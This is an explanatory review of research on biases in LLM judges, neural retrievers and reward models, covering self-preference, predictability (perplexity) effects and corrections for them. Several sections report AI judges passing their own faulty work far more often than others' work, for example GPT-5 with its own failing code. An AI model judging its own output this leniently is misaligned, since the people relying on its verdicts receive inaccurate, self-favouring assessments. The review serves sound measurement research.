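*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tests predictability and recognition separately. In rubric-based evaluation, a judge decides whether a single answer meets each requirement on a list, rather than comparing two answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins used 12 models as both writers and judges on three sets of tasks. A computer program can check the answers for two of them: IFEval, whose prompts contain instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The third, HealthBench, consists of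 medical conversations with more subjective requirements, so they used a majority vote of five models as the reference.

Their measure compares a judge's mistakes about its own work with its mistakes about others':

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 programming tests that its own code failed, or 38%. It wrongly passed only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. The ratio of these two rates is 20, whereas a lenient judge that wrongly passes everyone's work equally often would have a ratio of 1.

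Much of this arises because GPT-5's errors are harder to spot, since a strong programmer's mistakes are usually subtler than a weak one's. The ratio fell to 5.5 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 12.8) when the researchers compared GPT-5 only with Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tests that both had failed. Some of the remaining gap may reflect difficulty too, because two programs can fail the same test for reasons that aren't equally easy to spot. On HealthBench, however, the two Llama 4 judges were stricter with their own answers than with other models' (ratios of 0.71 and 0.80).

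The researchers also grouped answers by perplexity for the nine open models, whose probabilities were available. If judges favour their own answers only because those answers are predictable, the ratio should be close to 1 when all the answers are highly predictable. The researchers also asked each judge whether it had written each answer, then compared the answers it identified as its own with the rest. The table gives the ratios.

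| Task | Most predictable quarter of all answers | Own answers the judge recognised | Own answers it did not recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

Predictability alone does not explain the ratio of 1.48 in programming, unless the grouping was so coarse that a judge's own answers were still more predictable than the other answers in the same quarter. On the other two tasks, predictability could account for nearly all of the self-preference, since little remained after grouping. The judges' own answers were rarely in the less predictable quarters, so the results for those quarters are unreliable.

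Recognition made a clear difference in programming. Judges were lenient with their own code when they recognised it and strict when they didn't. On IFEval, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. On HealthBench, judges treated the answers they recognised as their own much like answers they hadn't written, and were stricter with the few of their own that they failed to recognise.

The split by recognition also has a weakness, because the judge's assessment of an answer could affect whether it labels the answer as its own. If a judge treats working code as more likely to be its own, it may attribute code that looks correct to itself and code that looks faulty to another source. The same pattern would then appear even if authorship had no effect on its verdicts.

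Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was much stronger when a judge compared two answers side by side than when it checked one answer against requirements. This fits the recognition explanation, since Panickssery and colleagues found that models were worse at identifying their own summaries when shown one summary at a time. But a side-by-side comparison could also make it easier to detect that one answer is more predictable than the other.

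### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. On MATH500, the rate for Qwen2.5-32B fell from 71% to 56%. A reasoning model built from the same base had a rate of 35%, though it was judging its own answers, not Qwen's.

A lower harmful rate may only mean that the judge has become better at the task. The results for reasoning are mixed when measured against the matched wrong-answer baseline. On MMLU, the surplus was lower with reasoning for all five judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested. On MATH500, it rose for two of the three Qwen judges, and for one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, it went from −2.8 to 18.4 points. Pombal and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before checking IFEval answers, and its ratio was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high.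 All three estimates are very uncertain, but they show no steady improvement with more reasoning.

### Mixed panels of judges

Another option is to combine the verdicts of judges from several families. If each judge favours only its own outputs, the others can outvote it. Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of a panel of five judges, each from a different family. The table compares each judge's ratio on LiveCodeBench with the panel's ratio for that judge's outputs.

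| Judge | Judge alone | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The panel greatly reduced the advantage of GPT-5's code but didn't remove it. The panel also passed faulty code from Llama and Gemma less than half as often as faulty code from unrelated models, so a panel can disadvantage some models even when it isn't favouring its members. On IFEval, where self-preference was already weaker, none of the reductions was statistically significant.

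Majority voting works best when judges make different mistakes, and these judges made some of the same ones. Pombal and colleagues looked at requirements that all 12 models had failed, so every "pass" was an error. The five judges still agreed more than chance would predict. If GPT-5's bugs are hard for any model to find, the other four judges may miss them too.

The choice of panel can also decide which model wins. Awuni and colleagues used a reference panel with one judge from each of the four families. Panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates reached a different result from the reference panel in 18.5% of comparisons. They recommend not letting any candidate's family dominate the panel, and recording how predictable each answer was to each judge.

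### Rewording answers to hide their author

If judges favour their own answers because they recognise them, disguising the answers should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced two words of a judge's answer with synonyms. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, chose the words, avoiding very common ones and any that appeared in the question. This made judges worse at recognising their own answers, especially the more capable judges.

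Heavy paraphrasing can make an answer less predictable as well as harder to recognize, so either change could explain a fall in self-preference. Replacing two words is a better test because it barely changes the average log-probability of a long answer. If that removed most of a judge's self-preference, recognition would be the more likely cause.

Any such test also needs the matched wrong-answer baseline. Roytburg and colleagues applied it to Mahbub and Feng's reading-comprehension task. Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30.0%, 6.5 points lower than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own 33.5%, which was 7.6 points lower. The older measure would have counted the 30.0% and 33.5% as harmful self-preference. Only the third judge, Llama 4 Scout, favoured its own wrong answers, by 6.5 points.

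## Search systems that rank predictable documents too high

The studies of LLM judges found that predictable text tends to get high scores, and that likelihood accounts statistically for much of a judge's preference for its own model family, but they could not show that predictability causes either effect. A study of document search tried to show causation. Many search systems use a neural retriever, a model that scores each document for its relevance to a query. Like an LLM judge, a retriever usually starts as a language model. It turns the query and the document into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and gives a higher score when the lists are more alike, without reasoning or writing as a judge does.

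### Machine-written versions rank higher

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, gave Llama 2 a large number of human-written documents with the instruction "Please rewrite the following text". They then put the originals and the rewrites into one collection and ran searches on it. In SciFact, a data set of scientific abstracts, a retriever called ANCE put a relevant original first for 15.3% of queries and a relevant rewrite first for 24.7%. To compare such figures across data sets, they used

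relative Δ = (*H* − *L*) / ½(*H* + *L*) × 100%,

where *H* is the ranking accuracy for human-written documents and *L* the accuracy for machine-written ones. For ANCE this is −9.4/20.0 = −47%, and a negative value means that the retriever favours machine-written text.

All four neural retrievers favoured the rewrites, on both SciFact and a set of Wikipedia pages. Two older methods that match keywords favoured the originals, perhaps because people wrote both the queries and the originals and tended to use the same words. Dai and colleagues call the neural retrievers' preference "source bias". They and their co-workers compared 50 pairs from each data set without knowing which version was which. They found the two versions equally relevant in 98% to 100% of pairs, and equally well written in 86% to 90%.

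The rewrites did have lower perplexity, meaning they were more predictable to BERT, an early Google language model that predicts each word from the words on both sides of it. Many neural retrievers are built from BERT or similar models, so a preference for predictable text could explain the bias.

### Using the source of a document to isolate perplexity

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, first had Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at several temperatures. Lower temperatures gave more predictable rewrites, and the retrieval model ANCE scored these higher. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 in all three data sets, but it appears to be based on the averages for each temperature, which give only a handful of points. Rewrites can also differ slightly in meaning, and this could affect the scores as much as a small difference in perplexity.

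They therefore used an instrumental variable, a method economists use when they can't run a controlled experiment. Suppose a school wants to know whether tutoring raises marks. Comparing students who attend with those who don't is misleading, because keen students attend more. The school could instead hand out free tutoring vouchers by lottery, which would serve as the instrument because they are unrelated to keenness. If students with vouchers attend two more sessions and score four points higher on average, each session is worth two points. This calculation is valid only if the vouchers affect marks solely through attendance.

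In the search study, the instrument is the document's source, *S*, which is 1 for a rewrite and 0 for an original. Perplexity, *P*, takes the place of attendance, and the relevance score, *R*, takes the place of marks. (The study seems to follow Dai and colleagues in using the logarithm of perplexity.) The estimate takes two regressions:

*P* = constant + *β*₁*S* + remainder

*R* = constant + *β*₂*P̂* + remainder.

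The first predicts perplexity from source alone. The second uses that prediction, *P̂*, to predict the relevance score. Because *S* has only two values, *P̂* does too, and the result reduces to a simple ratio:

*β*₂ = (average score of rewrites − average score of originals) / (average *P* of rewrites − average *P* of originals).

If rewriting lowers *P* by 0.4 and raises the score by 0.2, then *β*₂ = 0.2/(−0.4) = −0.5. Wang and colleagues estimated *β*₂ for six retrievers on general web queries (DL19), biomedical papers (TREC-COVID) and scientific articles (SCIDOCS). Asterisks mark estimates significant at the 5% level.

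| Retriever | DL19 | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −9.32* | −1.69* | −2.44 |
| RoBERTa | −28.15* | 2.42 | −6.42* |
| ANCE | −0.52* | 0.09 | −0.23 |
| TAS-B | −0.96* | −0.48* | −0.39 |
| Contriever | −0.02 | −0.05* | −0.02 |
| coCondenser | −0.69* | −0.32* | −0.26 |

Sixteen of the 18 estimates are negative, as expected if retrievers favour predictable text, and ten are significant, only one of them on SCIDOCS. The retrievers score on different scales, so RoBERTa's large numbers don't mean it is more biased than Contriever.

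The estimates for RoBERTa and ANCE on TREC-COVID are positive, which means that rewrites scored slightly lower than originals on average, though neither difference is significant. Yet both retrievers strongly favoured rewrites in their top three results on the same data (relative Δ of −48% and −34%), so an average effect of perplexity can't explain the bias there.

### Why language modelling might cause the bias

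Wang and colleagues argue that retrievers inherit the effect from their original training as language models. Training reduces a quantity called a loss. For language modelling the loss, *L*₁, is the document's log perplexity, and for retrieval the loss, *L*₂, is the negative of the relevance score. The gradient of a loss shows how it responds to small changes in the document's embedding, **d**. Under certain conditions, they derive

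∂*L*₂/∂**d** = **K** ⊙ ∂*L*₁/∂**d**,

where ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one and every entry of **K** is positive. A small change that makes every token more predictable would then also raise the relevance score.

The proof depends on three demanding conditions. The embeddings of a query and a relevant document must point in the same direction. The part of the model that turns embeddings back into words must have a particular mathematical form, which Wang and colleagues could not check directly because real models have a more complicated one. Finally, training for retrieval must leave the match between embeddings and words intact. The last step of the proof also moves a factor past a sum over tokens, which is valid only if the factor is the same for every token, but this factor varies between tokens. The result is better read as a suggestion of how the effect could arise than as a proof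 that it does.

As support for the theory, Wang and colleagues report that retrievers that predict text better also rank documents more accurately, except for Contriever. The theory would explain this, but so would the simpler idea that stronger models do both tasks better.

### Whether rewriting changes only perplexity

The ratio is accurate only if lower perplexity causes the entire difference in scores between rewrites and originals. Suppose that, of the 0.2 points that rewriting adds in the example above, only 0.05 come from lower perplexity and the rest from shorter or clearer text. The true effect is then 0.05/(−0.4) = −0.125, and the estimate of −0.5 is four times the true effect. The regressions can't detect this error because they have only one instrument and would fit equally well whether or not the other changes affected scores.

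Wang and colleagues state the assumption in an appendix but do little to test it. Three annotators compared 20 pairs for each data set and temperature and nearly always found the two versions equally relevant to the query. That makes a large change in meaning unlikely, but they weren't asked about length or style. Human judgement is also a weak test because a retriever may respond to differences that people don't notice, and perplexity is supposed to be one of them. Wang and colleagues accept that the effect of rewriting on meaning needs closer study.

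Length is one likely problem, since Llama 2's versions were usually shorter than the originals. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, had a different model write versions longer than the originals. Five existing retrievers trained on human relevance labels still favoured machine-written text on most data sets, but often by much less. On a scale from −1 (only machine-written results) to 1 (only human-written ones), the retriever TAS-B went from −0.121 to −0.042 on MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages. The new versions may have differed in more than length, but the result makes it hard to argue that source affects scores through perplexity alone. Huang and colleagues also found that rewrites use slightly rarer, more specific words.

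### Subtracting the effect from the score

Wang and colleagues' correction, Causal Diagnosis and Correction, removes the estimated effect of perplexity from each score:

corrected score = *R* − *β*₂*P*.

Take an invented original with a score of 10.00 and a *P* of 2.5, and a rewrite with a score of 10.15 and a *P* of 2.1. With *β*₂ = −0.5, the corrected scores are

original: 10.00 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 11.25

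rewrite: 10.15 + 0.5 × 2.1 = 11.20,

so the original moves into first place. If the true effect is only −0.125, the corrected scores should be 10.31 and 10.41, and the rewrite should stay first. An overestimate of *β*₂ therefore penalises documents for qualities that may deserve a higher score.

To test the correction, Wang and colleagues estimated *β*₂ from 128 DL19 training examples and applied it to the top ten results on all three data sets. The table gives relative Δ for the top three results before and after the correction.

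| Retriever | DL19 | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −23.7 → 5.9 | −39.6 → −18.4 | −2.9 → 29.2 |
| RoBERTa | −36.3 → 4.5 | −48.1 → −10.5 | −30.9 → 32.1 |
| ANCE | −21.0 → 35.0 | −33.6 → −1.9 | −1.6 → 26.3 |
| TAS-B | −49.2 → −10.0 | −73.4 → −37.4 | −1.9 → 23.5 |
| Contriever | −21.9 → −5.3 | −62.3 → −31.3 | −7.0 → 1.6 |
| coCondenser | −19.0 → 9.6 | −68.0 → −45.4 | −6.0 → 1.1 |

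Every figure moved towards human-written text. In five of the 18 cases, the retriever ended up with a larger bias than before, but in the opposite direction. Four of these were on SCIDOCS, where most retrievers had little bias to begin with. Ranking accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed by less than two points in every case except BERT on TREC-COVID, where it fell from 53.7 to 45.9.

Wang and colleagues take these results as support for their explanation, but the support is weak. With a negative *β*₂, the correction adds points for high perplexity, and human-written documents have higher perplexity on average. The correction would therefore move them up the ranking even if the retriever had never responded to perplexity.

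### Evidence that the bias comes from retrieval training

If the bias came from language modelling, retrievers built from language models should show it before any training on human relevance labels. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested this by tracking the bias in retrievers through different kinds of training. The table gives Contriever's relative Δ for the top result.

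| Contriever's training | SciFact | NQ320K (Wikipedia pages) |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| The data set's own human-written documents | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| Llama 2's rewrites of those documents | −57.1 | −49.7 |

Contriever favoured human-written text until it was trained on MS MARCO, and training on NQ320K's originals or their rewrites pushed it strongly in opposite directions. The other three retrievers showed less consistent patterns. Training on MS MARCO shifted rankings towards machine-written text in only five of Xion and Nejdl's eight comparisons, although they conclude that the shift is consistent. In the other three comparisons, a retriever that had strongly favoured rewrites came to favour them less, or to slightly favour originals. Even so, retrievers favoured rewrites after the training in seven of the eight comparisons.

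Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity with the retriever itself, by attaching BERT's word-prediction head to it. If retrievers rely on perplexity, they should usually give the higher score to the version with lower perplexity. They did so about half the time, as expected by chance, and Contriever did so only 42.2% of the time on SciFact. This counts against the perplexity explanation, but Contriever was also the exception when Wang and colleagues used a similar measure, so the attached head may not work well with Contriever.

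Huang and colleagues propose that retrievers learn the preference from their training data. In MS MARCO, passages that people labelled relevant have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection (by 0.21 standard deviations), and machine rewrites have lower perplexity than originals (by 0.27). Predictable wording is a somewhat valid cue to relevance during training, and a retriever that learns to use it will later favour rewrites that are no more relevant. The average preference shrank from −0.097 with the usual mixture of irrelevant training passages to −0.023 when they were all passages labelled relevant to other queries, which removes most of the difference in writing. Accuracy fell only from 0.493 to 0.475. However, the change may also have made the irrelevant passages easier to reject, so writing style may not fully explain the smaller preference.

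Perplexity may be only a small part of what these retrievers learn. Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, its correlation with the relevance score was between −0.021 and −0.033, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in scores at most. Most of the variation in scores reflects whether a document is on the right topic, so a weak effect could still determine which of two versions of the same text ranks higher. Huang and colleagues also tried a correction that doesn't involve perplexity, in which they removed the average difference between rewrites and originals from each document's embedding. This left 51.2% of the bias, while Wang and colleagues' method left 64.5% on the same data.

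### Applying the correction to an LLM judge

To correct an LLM judge in this way, a developer would need the perplexity of every answer, ideally measured with the judge itself. If the judge only picks the better of two answers, there is no score to adjust, so the developer would have to correct the probability of each verdict instead.

The developer would also have to show that perplexity affects the judge before correcting for it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), for example, length and style were the best predictors of how differently two versions of a Gemma judge scored a text. But shortening 24 texts by about 30%, while keeping their claims and numbers, changed the gap between the judges by only 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.21). Removing hedges and emphasis had a similarly small effect. Correcting for either feature would have adjusted for something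 that wasn't causing the disagreement.

Rewording an answer to change its perplexity also changes other features of the text, which is the same problem the search study had. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* that simple comparisons of texts can therefore give badly biased estimates, and they adjust statistically for the other features. *RATE* (2024), a method for studying reward models, instead rewrites each text twice. If this method were applied to perplexity, the first rewrite would make an answer less predictable and the second would make it predictable again. Since both versions would be machine rewrites, comparing them should cancel many of the unintended changes.

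Subtracting the full effect of perplexity from an LLM judge's scores would usually overcorrect them, even if the effect were estimated accurately. Wang and colleagues assume that perplexity should have no influence on relevance, but human raters of writing quality also reward predictable sentences, so only the judge's extra reliance on predictability needs correcting. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial that uses simulated data, shows how to estimate this kind of excess for length by regressing the difference between the LLM's score and the human score on the length of the text. In its data, each standard deviation of extra length added 0.23 points more to the LLM's score than to the human score. A developer could run the same regression with perplexity instead of length, multiply the slope by each answer's distance from the average perplexity, and subtract the result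 from the LLM's score. The developer would need human ratings for a sample of answers from each task, because an estimate from one task may not suit another, as the overcorrection on SCIDOCS shows.

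## Whether training gives a judge a taste for predictable writing

Search systems trained on passages that people label relevant may learn from those labels to favour predictable text. LLM judges could learn a similar preference in post-training, from people's choices between answers. If people prefer answers that are easy to process, as the experiments on human fluency suggest, a model trained on those choices might learn both to write predictable text and to rate it highly.

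### Typical answers in preference data

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call people's preference for conventional text "typicality bias". They model the reward for an answer as

reward = usefulness + *α* × log *P*(answer | prompt) + noise,

where *P* is the probability a base model assigns to the answer. If *α* is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

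To estimate *α*, they used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, then tested whether the difference in average log-probability per token predicted which answer people found more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with that of GLM 4.5. In this model, raters prefer an answer that is 0.5 nats per token more predictable with probability

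1/(1 + e^(−0.57 × 0.5)) = 57%.

Using all 28,283 pairs and controlling statistically for correctness gave slightly lower estimates, 0.46 and 0.49.

Equally correct answers can differ in clarity and completeness, and both make an answer more helpful. Clear writing is often predictable, so part of *α* may be a reward for real quality.

*Verbalized Sampling* also derives what this reward would do to a model's writing. After ideal training, the probability of an answer is proportional to

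*P*(answer | prompt)^*γ* × exp(usefulness/*β*), with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*,

where *β* sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. Suppose the base model chooses between two equally good jokes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If *γ* is 2, the trained model tells the first joke 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 69% of the time. This could help explain why chatbots tend to repeat the same few jokes.

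The size of this effect is unclear, because the researchers estimated *α* from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total. For a 100-token answer, an *α* of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. With *β* = 0.1, *γ* is then about 1.06, whereas putting 0.57 directly into the formula would give 6.7. Post-training also doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on examples can also be more varied than the text they imitate, depending on the model and data set.

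### Which styles reward models favour

Reward models learn to score answers from preference data, so they should pick up any typicality bias in that data. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which could also leave it with a preference for that model's style. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that reward models ranked answers from the model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models did.

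Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured style more finely. They computed how predictable 4,800 answers were to each of ten language models, then, for each model, subtracted the median for the other nine. A high value means that an answer is unusually predictable to that model compared with the others. They correlated these values with scores from five reward models. The table covers the four reward models that were trained from one of the ten language models.

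| Reward model | Correlation with the style of its own starting model | Correlation with the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 |

All five reward models favoured the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct most, although none started from it. Three of the four in the table also favoured their own starting model's style, but only weakly. A shared source of preference data, or better answers in the Qwen style, would explain the results better than a preference for their starting models' styles. The method can't detect a general preference for predictable text, because subtracting the median removes whatever is predictable to all ten models.

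There is stronger evidence that a starting model's probabilities can affect rewards. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". The log-probabilities of the original Gemma and Llama models differed in the same way, even before post-training. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. This shows that preference training doesn't erase the influence of a model's earlier probabilities, at least for one-word answers about values.

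### Two model families as writers

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested directly whether training changes a model's writing and its judging together in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*. They used seven-billion-parameter models from two open families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Both families start with a base model, which learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model then learns from pairs of answers ranked by preference in direct preference optimization (DPO). OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

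Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. Eleven of the 1,400 attempts were empty, which left 1,389 stories. The researchers measured each story's predictability in two ways. The outside measure was the story's average surprise per token under the other family's base model. The family measure was its surprise under its own family's fully trained model minus its surprise under that family's base model. A negative difference means that training made this kind of story more predictable to the family's model.

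| Stage that wrote the stories | Outside view: surprise per token | Family view: trained minus base, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 nats | +0.434 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.121 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.567 |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | −0.581 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 nats | +0.243 |
| Zephyr SFT | 24.9% lower | −0.139 |
| Zephyr DPO (final) | 24.0% lower | −0.325 |

The trained models wrote more predictably than their base models by both measures. The family view exaggerates the difference between the first and last stages, because a model is partly scoring its own stories in that comparison. OLMo-2's SFT and DPO stories don't have this problem, and they still show a clear drop from one stage to the next.

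In the outside view, the whole drop happened during SFT, before the models had learned from any ranked pairs, and DPO slightly reversed it. This is evidence against preference data being the main reason these two families write predictably, although the example answers used in SFT could have their own typicality bias.

### Why short texts can look unpredictable

Nik Khah and Bahreini initially made an error that could affect other studies of perplexity. They scored each story without its prompt, so the scoring model had no information about the topic and assigned the first few tokens very low probabilities. The high surprisal of these tokens dominates a short story's average but has little effect when averaged over hundreds of tokens. One OLMo-2 story consisted only of the word "Silence" and scored 6.2 nats per token, about three times the average for a base model's stories.

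Suppose each of the first five tokens of any text has a surprisal of 6 nats and each later token has a surprisal of 2. A 10-token text then averages (30 + 10)/10 = 4 nats per token, and a 200-token text averages (30 + 390)/200 = 2.1, even though the two are equally predictable after the fifth token. A judge that gave longer texts higher scores only because of their length would therefore appear to favor predictable writing.

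The researchers corrected this by putting the writing prompt before each story and averaging over only the story's tokens. Before rescoring, they wrote down their predictions, including a drop of about 7% to 10% for OLMo-2 in the outside view, and the new scores matched them.

Dividing by the number of tokens therefore doesn't remove every effect of length.

### Checking that the judges can judge

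The same seven models also served as judges. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers showed each model two stories and had it complete the sentence "The more creative response is Response". They compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token and averaged the results over both orders of the stories. In a second version they replaced "creative" with "better".

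A model that can't tell good stories from bad ones will still produce probabilities, so the researchers first tested whether each judge preferred 60 intact stories to copies with the words in random order. They set the pass mark at 80% in advance.

| Judge | Chose the intact story as "better" | Chose the intact story as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 97% | 47% |
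| OLMo-2 DPO | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | 98% | 40% |

Every trained judge failed when asked about creativity. Most tended to answer "A" whichever story came first, but Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that this model equates "creative" with "unusual", which would favor scrambled text.

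All seven judges passed when asked which story was better, so those results are more trustworthy. The question was accidentally ungrammatical ("The more better response"), but the two SFT judges also passed with correct grammar. The standard for passing was still low, as the judges chose the right story only 50% to 70% of the time when the alternative was written for a different prompt.

### How little the judges changed

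In the main test, each judge compared 200 pairs of intact stories, 20 for each prompt, all written by the other family. The two stories in a pair always came from different stages of training. For each judge, the researchers fitted

*p* = *a* + *b* × (difference in surprise) + *c* × (difference in log length),

where *p* is the probability of choosing the first story. A negative *b* means that the judge favours the more predictable story when length is equal. If training taught judges to like predictable writing, *b* should become more negative from stage to stage. The table gives *b* for "better", in percentage points per nat.

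| Judge | *b* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −5.7 | −12 to −1 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −4.8 | −11 to +1 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −6.4 | −16 to +3 |
| OLMo-2 final | −6.9 | −18 to +3 |
| Zephyr base | +2.4 | −1 to +6 |
| Zephyr SFT | +2.3 | −2 to +8 |
| Zephyr DPO | +7.6 | −3 to +20 |

OLMo-2's judges slightly favored predictable stories, but the base model already did so before post-training. The slope changed by only 1.2 percentage points per nat between the base and final models, or about 0.5 percentage points for the average pair, which differed by 0.40 nats. Zephyr's estimates moved in the opposite direction.

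With only ten prompts, a small effect could go unnoticed, so the researchers also calculated how large a shift the data allow. The 95% upper bound for OLMo-2's final judge was 6.0 points per nat when they measured surprise with OLMo-2's own base model. That is 2.7 points for an average pair. For a pair with a wider difference than nine-tenths of the others, 0.82 nats, it is

6.0 × 0.82 = 4.9 points.

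The equivalent bound for Zephyr was 4.3 points.

These shifts are small in absolute terms, but OLMo-2's base judge favoured the predictable story by only about 2.6 points on an average pair, so the data can't rule out that training doubled its preference. They do make it unlikely that training gave these judges the whole preference that Zhang and colleagues estimated for people. Their *α* of 0.57 corresponds to about 14 points per nat near a tie, roughly twice the largest upper bound for any trained judge. This comparison is rough because the human ratings concerned a chatbot's answers, not stories, and a judge's probabilities may not be on the same scale as people's choices.

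### What the null result leaves open

The main weakness is that stories from later training stages were more predictable. A judge could favour a later story because it was better written, or dislike it for some other feature of trained models' prose, and either would affect *b*. When the researchers added the difference in training stage to the regression, the slopes for OLMo-2's DPO and final judges changed from negative to slightly positive. The researchers therefore claim only that they found no growing preference for predictable writing, not that the judges like or dislike it.

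The two researchers tried to produce pairs of stories by the same model, Zephyr's final version, that differed in predictability but not in quality. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 did, by an average of 0.77 nats per token, but it also seemed to make them less coherent. The researchers rated four pairs without knowing which story was which. They gave all the ordinary stories 5 out of 5 for coherence, and the higher-temperature ones 2, 3, 4 and 4. In the story that scored 2, a river on a map turns out not to have existed for centuries. The story that scored 3 was more predictable than its ordinary counterpart, so unpredictability can't explain its lower score. The researchers also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. Two of the four less predictable ones they rated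 had serious breaks in logic.

Across both sets, the raters preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. A judge with the same preference might be right about quality, so the researchers ran no judges on these stories. Eight pairs and two raters can't establish how predictability relates to quality, but the attempt shows how hard it is to apply the fixed-quality test to fiction. Human-written stories with reliable quality ratings might work better.

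The study also covers only two small families that are old by current standards, and only very short fiction, much of which a 220-token limit may have cut off. No judge read its own family's stories or assessed whether a statement was true, so the study tested neither self-preference nor judgments of truth. Training could leave a judge's taste in stories unchanged and still make it more willing to accept a familiar-sounding falsehood. The result is compatible with Wataoka and colleagues' finding that some post-trained judges respond to perplexity more than people do, because a judge can have that tendency before post-training.

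### Other habits that training teaches

Training did change the judges in other ways. When asked which story was more creative, both families favoured longer stories more strongly after training, and their answers depended more on the order of the stories. For OLMo-2, the average difference between the two orders rose from 15 to 37 percentage points. When asked which story was better, Zephyr's judges also favoured longer stories more after training, but OLMo-2's favoured shorter ones.

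In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found a likely source of habits like these in a data set that developers use to train reward models. They examined 2,500 examples. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, that answer was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. Reward models trained on that data set disagreed with most people in more than half of the comparisons involving jargon or vagueness. Jargon probably makes an answer less predictable, so a general preference for predictable text wouldn't explain the jargon result. A judge can learn from preference data to overvalue several surface features without learning to value predictability itself.

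### A larger judge and machine-written stories

A larger judge did clearly prefer the style of AI-written fiction. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama-3.3-70B and 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them. The table gives average ratings for five of the qualities.

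| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Llama rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, while people did so on only two, elaboration and authenticity. But counting significant differences overstates the disagreement. On overall creativity, the gap was 0.10 for Llama and 0.11 for people, and Llama's was significant only because nearly all its ratings were close to 5. On novelty and fluency, though, Llama's gaps were much larger than people's.

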